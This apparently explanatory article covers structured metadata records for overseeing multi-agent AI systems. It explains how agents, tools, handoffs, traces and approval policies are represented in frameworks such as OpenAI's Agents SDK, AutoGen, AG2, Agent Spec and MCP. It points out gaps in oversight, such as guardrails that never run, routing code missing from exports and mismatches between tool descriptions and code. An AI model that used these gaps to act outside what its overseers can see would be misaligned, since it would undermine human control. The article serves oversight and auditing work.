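# Structured metadata about agents, tools and handoffs for overseeing multi-agent systems

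## What is a metadata record of a multi-agent system, and who uses it?

A metadata record of a multi-agent system is a machine-readable description of its agents, the purpose of each, the tools each can use, and which agents can pass work to which others. People who monitor, audit or authorise such systems (overseers) use the record to learn what the system consists of, ideally without reading the source code. The record describes the system as its developers set it up. It doesn't show what the system did in a particular run or restrict what the system can do.

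### From chatbot to agent

In a chatbot, a language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is the same kind of model running in a loop with instructions and tools, so that it can act as well as answer. A tool is a function or an outside service, such as a database search or a payment system. To use one, the model produces structured text with the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software, not the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then produces either another call or a reply.

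*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent engineering, treats an agent as a foundation model plus an "execution harness", the software around it. In its account, the model alone doesn't determine what information reaches it, which actions it may take, where the system keeps its state or how anyone checks the results. The harness determines these things, and almost everything in a metadata record describes the harness. If a company swaps one model for another, the record may change by only one line while the system's behaviour changes a great deal.

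A model receives a description of each tool, but not the code behind it. The description consists of a name, a plain-language text and a schema for the inputs. OpenAI's developer guide *Agent definitions*, for example, defines a tool named `get_weather` with the text "Return the weather for a given city" and one input, the city. The sample function behind it reports sunshine for every city, which nobody could tell from the description. Tool definitions in the Model Context Protocol, an open protocol through which servers offer tools and data to agents, have the same three parts, plus optional extras such as a display title and icons.

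A multi-agent framework is a software library in which developers define several agents and how work passes between them. One example is OpenAI's Agents SDK, which reached version 0.24.0 in October 2026. Developers using it configure each agent with instructions, tools, guardrails (automatic checks on inputs and outputs) and handoffs, which transfer control over a task from one agent to another.

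OpenAI advises starting with one agent and splitting it only when part of the work has different needs, such as different tools or a different approval policy. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out that organisations also end up with several agents because business units automate their own work separately. The units then have to deal with each other. For example, an agent that processes new employees depends on the agents that run IT access and payroll. They also warn that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together, because errors spread and grow as agents interact. If they are right, an overseer needs a record of the connections between agents as well as a list of the agents and their tools.

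### A support desk with three agents

An invented company runs its support desk on three agents. A customer's message goes first to Triage, which has no tools and can hand off to Billing or Records. Records can search the customer database and hand off to Billing. Billing can read invoices and issue refunds, but cannot hand off to any other agent. A bare record of this system might look as follows.

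```json
{
  "agents": [
    {
      "name": "Triage",
      "purpose": "Sort incoming customer requests",
      "tools": [],
      "handoffs": ["Billing", "Records"]
    },
    {
      "name": "Records",
      "purpose": "Find a customer's account details",
      "tools": ["search_customer_records"],
      "handoffs": ["Billing"]
    },
    {
      "name": "Billing",
      "purpose": "Answer invoice questions and issue refunds",
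      "tools": ["read_invoice", "issue_refund"],
      "handoffs": []
    }
  ]
}
```

The live system also contains three things not shown above: the payment key that the refund function needs to move money, the current customer's session, and the system prompts, which are the full instructions the developers wrote for each agent. The key and the session are easy to leave out because neither is part of the design. System prompts are a harder case because they are as much a part of the declared design as the tool lists, but a company may still have good reasons not to share them.

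Drawn as a diagram, with agents as points and handoffs as arrows, this small record has three arrows and two routes to a refund: Triage to Billing, and Triage to Records to Billing. Triage's tool list is empty, but it is one handoff away from the only tool in the system that moves money. An overseer who checks each agent's tools separately will miss this connection and mark Triage as harmless.

### Handoffs, and agents that serve as tools

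One agent can involve another in two ways, which are easy to confuse in a diagram. In a handoff, the first agent passes control to the second. If Triage hands a customer to Billing, Billing writes the next reply and Triage leaves the conversation. Triage can instead use Billing as a tool, in which case Billing does a bounded piece of work and returns the result, while Triage keeps control and writes the reply. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* frames the choice as a question of which agent owns the final answer to the user. Docker's *Handoff Tool* makes the same distinction between `handoff`, after which the receiving agent talks directly with the user, and `transfer_task`, which delegates a sub-task and collects the result.

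OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that the SDK presents each handoff to the model as another tool, named by default after the destination agent, so a handoff to a "Refund Agent" becomes `transfer_to_refund_agent`. In this SDK, the model behind Triage would be given two tools, one for each handoff, although Triage's tool list is empty. An overseer who had only the model's list would have to guess from the names which tools return a result and which transfer the conversation to another agent, so a record needs separate fields for tools and handoffs.

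When one agent hands off to another in OpenAI's SDK, the receiving agent gets the entire conversation so far by default. Suppose the Records agent looks up a customer's account and then hands off to the Billing agent. Billing has no search tool, but it still receives the search results unless the developer has added a filter to remove them. A list of each agent's tools therefore doesn't show all the information an agent may receive. The model can also attach a small structured note to a handoff, such as a reason ("duplicate charge") and a priority, which the developer's code can log as the transfer happens.

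An agent's position in a chain also affects which of its checks run. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. An input guardrail on the Billing agent would therefore appear in the configuration but would never run in conversations that started with the Triage agent.

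### Configuration, trace and policy

The guardrail that is documented but never runs is one example of a wider problem. Overseers have three different sets of information about a system like this one, and they make mistakes when they treat one set as if it were another.

The declared configuration is the set of agents, instructions, tools and handoffs that the developers wrote down. A metadata record describes that configuration, and an export is the record written out of the framework for people or other software to read. The configuration is useful because it covers things that have not happened. If no customer has ever reached Billing through Records, no log contains that route, but the configuration has included it since before the first customer wrote in.

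The available handoffs can also change at runtime. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes an `is_enabled` setting for every handoff, which can be a function that the system evaluates at runtime. The arrow from Records to Billing might therefore exist for some customers and not for others. Developers can also generate an agent's instructions at runtime, and a custom handoff can choose its destination in code when it is called. An arrow in an export therefore shows only that a handoff may be possible under some conditions, and a missing arrow rules out a handoff only if the export accounts for these cases.

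A trace is the record of one run, made of timed entries (spans) for events such as model calls, tool calls and handoffs. OpenAI's SDK produces traces by default, and according to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, they normally include tool call outputs and guardrails too. Only a trace can show that Billing issued a particular refund on Tuesday after a handoff from Records, but it can't show what the design forbids. If a thousand traces contain no refund that came through Records, the design may forbid that route, or it may permit the route and never have had occasion to use it. Developers can also reduce what is traced, so a missing span doesn't prove that nothing happened.

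An enforced permission policy is a set of rules that software outside the model applies to an action before the action takes effect. In OpenAI's SDK, a developer can mark a tool such as `issue_refund` as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the SDK records an interruption instead of running the function, and returns the pending call to the application with a saved state. A person or policy code approves or rejects the call, and the same run resumes where it stopped. This also works when the tool belongs to an agent reached through a handoff. An overseer can learn from the policy whether a refund would go through without a person reviewing it. A tool list doesn't show this, and traces show it only for past runs.

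A sentence in Billing's system prompt that forbids refunds above £100 is part of the configuration, not a policy in this sense. The model may follow it nearly always, but nothing intercepts the call when it doesn't. The approval mark is both configuration and policy, because developers declare it in the tool's definition and the running system enforces it. Other limits may sit outside the framework. If the payment provider caps how much the company's key can refund in a day, that cap may be the strongest control on refunds, but no export from the framework will contain it.

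Suppose somebody asks whether Triage can issue a refund. The configuration shows that it can't, but that it can hand the customer to an agent that can. Last month's traces might show that forty conversations that began at Triage ended in a refund. If the developers have marked the refund tool as needing approval, the policy shows that no refund goes out until somebody approves it. All three answers are correct, but a person who has only one of them will probably misunderstand how the system handles refunds.

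### Who reads the record, and for what

Overseers come to a record with different questions, and they need it from different moments in time.

Someone who monitors the running system can use the record to check whether a run is staying within the design. If a trace contains a handoff from Billing back to Triage that isn't in the record, either the system is doing something its developers didn't declare or the record is out of date. An outdated record is the more mundane explanation and worth ruling out first. For monitoring, the record has to match the version now running.

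An auditor usually consults the record later, to learn about a particular date. If a customer disputes a refund from March, the auditor needs to know what the system could do in March and who had set it up that way. Today's record is little help if somebody added the arrow from Records to Billing in June. The auditor needs the March version and some reason to believe that it describes the system that ran then.

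People who decide on permissions want to know what would happen if they gave a particular tool to a particular agent. In the support desk, giving `issue_refund` to Billing makes refunds reachable from any conversation that Triage or Records can hand to it. A developer who adds a new handoff into Billing also widens access to refunds, even though no tool list in the record changes. A company that reviews only changes to tools will miss the new handoff.

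### Where the idea came from

The argument for such records predates most of the frameworks that now produce them. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that governing agents requires "visibility", meaning information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. They worried that agents take humans out of the loop and can do several consequential things before anyone notices. They also worried about agents that start other agents, because stopping the first may require stopping the rest, and they noted that there was no method for telling when an agent had created another.

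"Visibility into AI Agents" assesses three kinds of measure. Agent identifiers would show the other parties to an interaction that an agent is involved, and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring would flag bad behaviour as it happens, and it needn't keep logs, much as a chat filter can delete a message without storing it. Activity logs would preserve certain inputs and outputs so that investigators could trace the cause of a harm afterwards. The paper describes real-time monitoring as best suited to violations of clear rules, such as limits on an agent's tools and permissions, which someone must already have written down.

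The closest precursor of the metadata record is part of the identifier proposal. Chan and colleagues suggested attaching extra information to an identifier, and called this information an "agent card". (The Agent2Agent protocol has since used the name Agent Card for a different document, a JSON file in which an agent describes itself to others.) Their card would list, among other things, the agent's tools, its permissions, its goal, and whether a user or another agent had created it. The goal would have two entries, one for what the user specified and one for what the system appears to be achieving, so the card already distinguished declared goals from observed ones. The card is broader than a metadata record in one way, since it could also identify the user and other people the agent had dealt with. It includes less about connections between agents. The description of an instance covers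 other agents as its possible creators or as something it can start through a tool, and there is no entry for permitted handoffs.

The paper did not call for immediate adoption. It emphasized privacy, because information about agents that carry out a person's errands is close to being information about that person. It also argued for collecting more detail when an activity is riskier.

Two years on, outsiders still have little information about AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds visibility limited, even though developers can design AI agents, unlike human ones, to record their own activity automatically and in detail. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, with 45 fields of information for each. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, about a sixth. Among the fields that concern safety,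 135 of 240 had no public information. Most of the agents don't disclose by default that they are AI.

Staufer and colleagues based those figures on public material and correspondence with developers, and ran no experiments on the agents, so a blank means they found nothing public, though the safeguard may still exist. They also left out company-internal systems and development frameworks. The index is therefore good evidence of what a customer or regulator can find out about a finished product, but it doesn't show what the company behind a support desk can learn about its own three agents.

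## What do multi-agent frameworks export about agents and handoffs?

A company that runs its own support desk has an advantage over an outside researcher because its framework can often export a description of the system, though how useful that description is depends heavily on the framework. Most exports include the agents' names, some text about what each agent does and the fixed links between agents. They cover tools less consistently and omit nearly everything that developers wrote as a function, including rules about who may receive a handoff and when. Many of these gaps exist because framework developers mostly built the exports for debugging, drawing diagrams or rebuilding an agent elsewhere.

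### Where developers state an agent's purpose

OpenAI's *Agents*, a guide to the TypeScript edition of its Agents SDK, describes two fields that can state an agent's purpose. The `instructions` field is the system prompt for the agent's own model. The `handoffDescription` field is a short text given to the models behind other agents when they can hand off to this one. The handoff description is closer to what an overseer wants, because OpenAI advises developers to keep it short and concrete, whereas instructions mix the agent's job with constraints and style.

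Handoff descriptions are optional, though. The SDK code published by OpenAI builds the text for each handoff from a template that names the destination agent and adds the handoff description if there is one. If nobody wrote one for Billing, the text would only identify Billing as the agent that receives the request, and any further guidance would have to come from Triage's own instructions. In OpenAI's example, the booking and refund agents have no handoff descriptions, and the triage agent's instructions contain the rule for choosing between them. A company that follows this example and then removes system prompts from its export also removes the only explanation of when each handoff should happen.

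Developers can also store a prompt on OpenAI's platform and refer to it from the agent's definition. In one example, the reference consists of an identifier, a version number and a variable for the customer's tier, free or "pro". An overseer with access to the platform could find the right prompt from a record of all three.

Other formats vary in how much they separate an agent's purpose from its prompt. Oracle's *Agent Spec specification (version 26.1.2)* defines the Open Agent Specification, or Agent Spec, a format for describing agents independently of any one framework. Every agent has a system prompt and an optional description. The *AgentSpec* in AG2, a framework that branched off from Microsoft's AutoGen, has a prompt but no description, so a reader has to work out the agent's purpose from the prompt developers wrote for its model.

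### An AutoGen export, field by field

AutoGen has one of the more complete exports. Its `dump_component()` method converts an agent or team into JSON, and `load_component()` turns the JSON back into a working object. Microsoft's *Serializing Components* gives the full output for an agent named `assistant`. The developer's code for this agent sets only a name, a model, two handoff destinations and a one-line system message.

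The export opens with fields that every AutoGen component has. `provider` gives the Python class, `component_type` is `agent`, and two numbers give the versions of the format and the component class. Neither number tracks the company's own revisions, so an auditor can't use them to tell March's prompt from June's. The `description` in this outer layer is empty.

A second `description`, inside the `config` part, reads "An agent that provides assistance with ability to use tools." AutoGen, not the developer, supplied this sentence, and the agent has no tools apart from its handoffs. In the sample code, the line that would set the tools is commented out, with a note that AutoGen doesn't yet support serialising them, and the JSON has no tools field. The system message also tells the model to use tools. A reader of the export therefore sees tools mentioned twice but never listed, and can't tell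 whether the agent has none or the export left them out.

Each handoff has four fields. For the first one they are:

| Field | Value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| `target` | `flights_refunder` | The agent that takes over |
| `name` | `transfer_to_flights_refunder` | The tool that the model calls to make the transfer |
| `description` | "Handoff to flights_refunder." | The text that the model receives about that tool |
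| `message` | "Transferred to flights_refunder, adopting the role of flights_refunder immediately." | The text that AutoGen adds to the conversation at the transfer |

The developer typed only the target, and AutoGen generated the other three values from it. They show how the transfer works, but not why or under what conditions it happens.

The second handoff has the target `user`, with the same four fields and the same generated wording. This target is a stand-in for a person, which Microsoft exports separately with the description "A human user". So one handoff brings a human into the conversation, and the other passes the conversation to software that, judging by its name, issues refunds. The difference matters a great deal for oversight, but the two entries don't show it, so the reader has to look up each target.

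That lookup can fail. Microsoft's next example exports a team whose only participant is `assistant`. Both handoffs are still in the JSON, although neither `flights_refunder` nor `user` belongs to the team. This is harmless in a tutorial, but in a company's export, a handoff to a missing agent could be left over from a deleted agent or could mean that the export covers only part of the system. A short script that compares handoff targets with agent names would find every such case, and it's probably the easiest check an overseer can run on a record like this.

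The team is also round-robin, meaning participants take turns in a fixed order. The team type, not the handoff list, determines who speaks next, so a diagram drawn from the handoffs alone would show the wrong speaking order.

The export includes some of the limits that AutoGen enforces. The team's record has a termination condition that stops the run after two messages. In another example, the run ends after five messages or at a stop message, whichever comes first.

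Microsoft warns developers to load AutoGen components only from sources they trust, because loading one can run code in the file. An auditor who receives an AutoGen export from a supplier should therefore read it as text rather than load it.

### Rules written as code

In one type of AutoGen team, a model chooses which agent speaks next, and developers can override the choice with a function called `selector_func`. Microsoft notes that AutoGen ignores this function when it writes or loads an export. Suppose the support desk were a team of this type, with a function that sends customers with fraud warnings on their accounts to Records before Billing. The export would list the three agents but omit the rule. A colleague who rebuilt the team from the file would get a system that looks complete but can send flagged customers straight to Billing.

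OpenAI's handoffs similarly combine data and code. In the OpenAI reference, a handoff object holds some values that JSON can represent: the tool's name and description, its input schema, the destination agent's name and a few switches. It also holds functions: the optional filter and availability check, and one that carries out the transfer and returns the agent that takes over. An export can record that these functions exist, and perhaps their names, but it can't easily record what they do.

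Even the exported destination can be wrong, because the handoff object stores the destination's name as text, separately from the function that returns the destination agent. Developers normally create handoffs with a helper that fills in both from the same agent, so they match. But if a developer builds the object by hand, the function can return a different agent from the one named, and the export would then contain an arrow to the wrong agent.

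The switches can also be misleading. For example, `nest_handoff_history` controls whether the next agent receives a summary of the earlier conversation instead of the full transcript. If it's empty on a particular handoff, the setting for the whole run applies, and that setting is not part of any agent. An overseer who wants to know how much of a customer's account history reaches Billing would therefore need the run's configuration as well as the agents' definitions. A developer can also attach a callback that runs whenever the handoff happens, so a handoff from Triage to Billing might start fetching data from the invoice system before Billing's model produces any output.

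AG2 separates data from code most strictly. Its `AgentSpec`, in the beta part of the library, has four fields: the agent's name, prompt, tool names and response schema. AG2 deliberately leaves out middleware (code that runs around an agent's operations and can alter or block them), callbacks, dependencies such as database connections, and prompts that a function generates. Whoever rebuilds the agent must supply these again.

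The method that rebuilds an agent from its spec also takes the model configuration and the hook for human involvement as separate inputs, because the spec has no field for either. An overseer who has only the spec therefore can't tell which model runs the agent or whether the agent ever consults a person. If middleware blocked the Billing agent from issuing refunds above £100, the spec wouldn't show that either. Someone restoring Billing from the spec after an outage could forget the middleware and leave the agent able to issue refunds of any size, with no change to its spec.

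`AgentSpec` has no field for handoffs either. Exported this way, the support desk becomes three descriptions with nothing between them.

AG2 has a reason to omit functions, which depend on libraries, open connections and other code around them. A file that included all of that would be fragile and, as Microsoft's warning shows, risky to open. But overseers can't tell that anything is missing, because an empty list of middleware looks the same as an unrecorded one. The export could safely include the names of an agent's middleware functions, so that an auditor would at least know what to ask for.

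### Tools as names, definitions or servers

AG2 records only the names of an agent's tools. When somebody rebuilds the agent, they supply a set of available tools, and AG2 looks up each recorded name in that set. If any names are missing, it stops with an error that lists them and the available ones. It checks only the names, so if a developer has rewritten `issue_refund` since the export so that it can also refund to a different card, the lookup still succeeds and the record stays the same. A recorded name can also stand for a toolkit, which bundles several tools, and then the list understates what the agent can do.

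Agent Spec stores a full definition for each tool: its name, description, inputs and outputs, but no code. Oracle also distinguishes tools by where they run:

- A `ServerTool` runs in the same environment as the agent.
- A `ClientTool` runs on the side of the application that called the agent, which returns the result.
- A `RemoteTool` is a call to an outside address.
- An `MCPTool` runs through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server.
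- A `BuiltinTool` comes with the software that runs the agent.

If `issue_refund` were a `RemoteTool`, an overseer could see in its record the web address it calls and perhaps a list of permitted addresses. If it were a `ServerTool`, the record would include the same description and inputs but not which payment system the function contacts. Every tool also has a `requires_confirmation` flag for actions that need a person's approval.

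Even a full tool definition may omit something that the tool uses. In an example from OpenAI, the schema for a tool that looks up the user's age lists no inputs. The developer's code passes the user's identity to the tool as local context, which never reaches the model. Someone reading the schema could guess only from the tool's name that it handles personal data.

Some agents get their tools from a server when they run, so no list of tools exists at export. Agent Spec represents such a source as a toolbox. The record of an MCP toolbox contains the connection to the server, and the software that runs the agent discovers the tools just before the agent uses them. By default, the agent gets every tool the server offers. If the server's operator later adds a `delete_customer` tool, the agent gets that too, and every field in its exported record remains accurate.

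Developers can prevent this with a filter. Each entry can be a tool's name, or a signature whose inputs must exactly match the names and types of the inputs to the server's tool. Agent Spec treats a missing tool or a mismatch as an invalid configuration, and Oracle recommends repeating the check each time the agent receives its tools. Whether an MCP toolbox has a filter is one of the first things worth checking in a record, because only a filter limits an open-ended source of tools to a list that somebody can review.

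The place where an agent's tools act may be recorded separately from the agent's definition. In OpenAI's *Agents API*, an agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and MCP servers. The sandbox or computer where it opens files and runs commands is a separate object, the environment. The agent's definition would be the same in an empty sandbox as on a machine with the company's customer files, even though the risks would differ.

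### Diagrams and configuration files

*Agent visualization* describes `draw_graph`, a function in OpenAI's SDK that takes one agent and draws it with its tools and the agents it can reach. Agents are yellow boxes, tools are green ellipses and MCP servers are grey boxes. Solid arrows show handoffs, and dotted or dashed arrows lead to tools and servers. The function saves the picture as a PNG image, which suits a person who wants to understand the design but is awkward for software that has to compare versions of it.

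A diagram can leave out part of a system because of the SDK version used to draw it. According to the guide, only recent versions draw MCP servers, and this is confirmed for version 0.2.8. The guide's example includes a triage agent with a weather tool, two handoffs and access to files through an MCP server. An older version would draw the tool and the handoffs but not the server, so the agent would appear to have no access to files.

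Agents that serve as tools are harder to see. The developer puts them in an agent's list of tools, so if Triage used Billing as a tool, Billing would presumably appear as one green ellipse alongside those for ordinary functions. Billing's refund tool would not appear unless Billing could also be reached by a handoff.

LangGraph, a framework in which developers build a graph of steps, can list the graph's structure as data. A tutorial on krishnaik.in calls `get_graph()` on a small ticket system with two steps, `categorise` and `write_reply`, and prints the nodes and edges. The developer wrote two edges, but the list has three because LangGraph adds one. The list therefore describes the compiled graph, which is closer to what will run than the developer's code is. The nodes aren't necessarily agents. Both steps in the tutorial are one-line functions that don't use a model. The list of nodes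 gives only the name of `write_reply`, so it doesn't show that this step promises every customer a refund. A LangGraph node is sometimes an agent and an edge is sometimes a handoff, but an overseer has to check.

Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen, can export a workflow as Mermaid or DOT, two text formats for diagrams. Text is more useful than an image here because a company can store it with the code and see at once when somebody has added an arrow to the diagram.

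Docker's agent framework doesn't need a separate export for this purpose. Developers declare agents in a YAML configuration file, where each agent can have a description and a `handoffs` list naming the agents it may pass the conversation to. The system runs from this file, so the declared handoffs can't become outdated as a diagram can. According to Docker, a handoff can reach only agents in the same file, and delegation to a remote agent goes through a separate toolset for the Agent2Agent protocol. An overseer who wants to know every agent that Triage can involve therefore has to read its toolsets as well as its handoffs.

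The table compares what these formats contain, as documented in October 2026.

| Format | Statement of purpose | Tools | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, agent and handoff objects | Instructions; optional handoff description | Full definitions, with MCP servers listed separately | Destination name, tool name and description, input schema, plus functions |
| OpenAI `draw_graph` | Agent names | One shape per tool, one box per MCP server | Arrows in an image |
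| AutoGen `dump_component` | Description and system message | Absent from the documented agent export | Target, name, description and message |
| AG2 `AgentSpec` | Prompt | Names | No field |
| LangGraph `get_graph` | Names of steps | No separate list in the basic output | Edges between steps, which may or may not be agents |
| Docker configuration file | Description | Toolsets | List of agent names |
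| Agent Spec 26.1.2 | Optional description; system prompt | Full definitions without code; toolboxes as connections | Relationships in a swarm, a manager's workers, or edges in a flow |

The first row describes objects inside a program. A company that wants them in a file has to write the export code itself and decide how to handle the functions.

### Swarms, managers and flows in Agent Spec

Of these formats, Agent Spec has the richest vocabulary for connections between agents. It describes most parts of a system as components, including agents, tools, model configurations and graph edges. Each component has an identifier, a type and a name, and components refer to one another by identifier. A configuration is invalid if two components share an identifier. AutoGen's handoffs refer to their targets by name alone, which is ambiguous if two departments each call an agent "Billing".

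Oracle defines three ways to arrange several agents. In a `Swarm`, the developer lists in advance which agents can call which others. The support desk fits this well, with three relationships: Triage to Billing, Triage to Records, and Records to Billing. An overseer could read the handoff graph directly from the list. The models' outputs determine which of the permitted calls happen in a given conversation.

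In a `ManagerWorkers` group, one agent assigns tasks to the others. If Triage were the manager, it could give work to Records and Billing. The definition provides no link between workers, so the route from Records to Billing would disappear, and anything Records found would reach Billing through Triage. An overseer would then have a single agent to watch, but that agent could misdirect every request.

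A `Flow` is a graph with a fixed layout. Its nodes are steps, such as running an agent, calling a tool or asking the user for input, and its control edges show which step can follow which. A branching node chooses the next step by looking up a value in a table. In a flow version of the support desk, the first step might classify the message as "invoice", "account" or "other", and the branching node would then send the message along the edge for that class. A model may still produce the classification, but the message can only follow one of those three edges. Of the three arrangements, the flow gives an overseer the best basis for predicting what the system will do.

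Flows can also record which data moves between steps. A data edge connects a named output of one node to a named input of another, so a reader might see that the customer number found in one step goes into the refund in the next. Information can also pass without a data edge. Developers can leave out the data edges, and then all steps read and write a shared set of variables by name. Agents inside a flow also share its conversation, and Oracle warns developers not to rely on sub-agents to keep information separate. If Records puts a customer's address into the conversation, Billing's model can receive it even with no data edge between them.

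Oracle designed Agent Spec so that different software (a runtime, in Oracle's term) can rebuild the same agent, and it therefore leaves many safeguards to the runtime. An agent's `human_in_the_loop` setting is a yes or no. The runtime determines when the agent pauses, what the person sees and how they approve an action. A tool's confirmation flag means that the runtime *should* obtain approval. Remote tools can have a list of permitted addresses, but a runtime may accept a tool without one, even if its address depends on values filled in at the last moment. Agent Spec covers enough that a company might reasonably adopt it as its oversight record, but two companies could load the same file into different runtimes and end up with different protection against a bad refund.

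Reuse causes another problem. Agent Spec lets developers specialise a base agent with extra instructions and tools, and the specialised version can override the human-in-the-loop setting. Suppose a company approves a general billing agent that pauses for a person, and another team specialises it for small refunds and switches the pause off. The file still contains the approved agent with its setting at "yes", so a reviewer has to read the specialisation to find out that the version in use runs without the pause.

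The format also has no dedicated field, on its base component or its agents, for who owns the agent, who approved it or where it is running. A runtime can rebuild an agent without this information. Companies can put it in the optional `metadata` field, which accepts anything (Oracle's examples are the positions and colours of boxes on a screen), but each company will invent its own names for it.

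Agent Spec is still useful, because a shared vocabulary would let one checking tool work on systems from several frameworks, and its rules about identifiers and matching inputs catch errors that looser formats allow. An overseer should treat an Agent Spec file as a description of what a runtime is supposed to build, and should also get the runtime's name, version and settings.

### A fuller record of the support desk

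The support desk's bare record listed agents, tools and handoffs by name. A version with the most useful parts of the formats above might look like this.

```json
{
  "system": "support_desk",
  "revision": "2026-10-05",
  "owner": "Customer Operations",
  "runtime": "OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0",
  "entry_agent": "triage",
  "agents": [
    {
      "id": "triage",
      "purpose": "Sort incoming customer requests",
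      "prompt_ref": "triage, version 9",
      "tools": [],
      "handoffs": [
        {
          "target": "billing",
          "use_when": "The customer asks about an invoice or refund",
          "enabled": "always",
          "history": "full"
        },
        {
          "target": "records",
          "use_when": "The customer's account is unclear",
          "enabled": "always",
          "history": "full"
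        }
      ]
    },
    {
      "id": "records",
      "purpose": "Find a customer's account details",
      "prompt_ref": "records, version 4",
      "tools": [
        {
          "name": "search_customer_records",
          "inputs": ["name", "email"],
          "approval": "none"
        }
      ],
      "handoffs": [
        {
          "target": "billing",
          "use_when": "The account is known and a refund is due",
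          "enabled": "function: account_is_verified",
          "history": "function: remove_search_results"
        }
      ]
    },
    {
      "id": "billing",
      "purpose": "Answer invoice questions and issue refunds",
      "prompt_ref": "billing, version 14",
      "tools": [
        {
          "name": "read_invoice",
          "inputs": ["invoice_id"],
          "approval": "none"
        },
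        {
          "name": "issue_refund",
          "inputs": ["invoice_id", "amount"],
          "approval": "person"
        }
      ],
      "handoffs": []
    }
  ]
}
```

Each handoff now has a reason in `use_when`, written for people as well as for the model. Prompts appear as references with version numbers, so an auditor can request the exact text without everyone who holds the record having a copy. Two entries on the handoff from Records to Billing begin with "function". From these, an overseer can tell that the handoff is conditional and which code to read, but not what `account_is_verified` checks. An entry of "always" distinguishes a handoff with no condition from one whose condition nobody exported.

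For overseers, this record includes the owner and the level of approval. The approval entry is a claim, so somebody should test it against the running system. The record lists inputs only by name, whereas a complete one would also include each tool's description and schema.

No framework in the table exports this whole record. AutoGen's documented export would give the company the three arrows but not the refund tool. AG2's would give it the name of the refund tool but none of the arrows. An overseer couldn't tell from the structured fields of either file alone that Triage is one handoff away from paying out money.

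## What do tool descriptions tell an overseer, and how accurate are they?

The fuller record of the support desk lists the name of `issue_refund`, its two inputs and its approval level. To learn what the tool does, an overseer would turn next to its definition, which shows how to call it and what its developer claims it does. The definition usually doesn't show whose authority the tool uses, which data it can reach or whether anyone can undo its effects. The developer's claims can also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found mismatches in about one in ten.

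### One definition, part by part

Suppose the company's payment provider offers the refund tool through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. The server might send this definition.

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "title": "Issue refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of a paid invoice. Use when the company charged a customer by mistake.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
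      "invoice_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": {
        "type": "number",
        "description": "Amount in pounds",
        "exclusiveMinimum": 0,
        "maximum": 100
      }
    },
    "required": ["invoice_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "refund_id": { "type": "string" },
      "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["pending", "paid"] }
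    },
    "required": ["refund_id", "status"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

A model calls a tool by its `name`. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, names should be unique within a server, but two servers can offer tools with the same name. The software that runs the agent then has to tell them apart, for example by adding the server's name as a prefix. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a test with two such servers in which the code editor Cursor added prefixes but still always ran the tool that came first in its list, whichever one the model had chosen. Records therefore need to include the server's name with the tool's, and even then a log of the model's choice may not match the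 tool that ran.

The first sentence of the `description` shows that the tool can make partial refunds and works on paid invoices. The second is advice to the model about when to use the tool. It isn't a limit, because nothing in the definition indicates that the server checks whether the charge was a mistake.

The input schema is more useful to an overseer because software can check calls against it. This one limits each refund to £100, although ten calls could still refund £1,000. It has no field for a card or account number, so the model can't choose where the money goes. If the provider added a free-text `destination` field, the tool would become much more dangerous while its name and description stayed the same. The specification requires servers to validate all inputs, but a definition can't show whether a particular server does.

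The tool may also collect information that its input schema doesn't list. A server can respond to a call by requesting more input, such as the user's name on another service, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. `issue_refund` could collect a date of birth this way. The optional schema keyword `x-mcp-header` copies an input into the web request's headers, where network equipment between the company and the server can read it. The specification advises developers not to use this keyword for passwords, keys or personal data. An overseer can search every tool definition for the keyword in seconds.

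Output schemas are optional. If a tool has one, the server must return structured results that match it, and the client should check that they do. Here the schema shows that a refund can be "pending", so the money may not have moved when the call returns. But the schema covers only the structured part of a result. The same result can contain free text, images and links to files, so the tool could still return the customer's home address even though its schema lists only two harmless fields.

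### What the definition leaves out

The definition of `issue_refund` would be the same whether the server used the company's payment key, which could probably refund any invoice, or the customer's own login, which might reach only that customer's invoices. The specification also lets a server offer different tools to callers with different permissions. An overseer who requests the tool list with an administrator's credentials may see tools that the Billing agent doesn't get, so it's better to use the agent's own credentials.

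A tool's declared inputs don't show which data the tool can reach. A tool that takes only an invoice number may read the customer's whole account. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, describes this as a general weakness of MCP. Servers declare the types of their inputs and outputs but not the capabilities they need, so a server that offers file search may also run arbitrary commands on the machine.

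Finally, no required field covers whether staff can reverse a refund, or for how long. The optional annotations come closest.

### Four hints about behaviour

Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) include four yes-or-no hints about what a tool does. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for MCP's C# software development kit, defines each hint and gives the value clients should assume when it is missing.

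| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed when missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, as opposed to only adding things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an unpredictable set of outside entities, as web search does | True |

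The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that aren't read-only. The defaults are deliberately pessimistic, so a client should assume that a tool with no annotations may do damage. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, many servers omit annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

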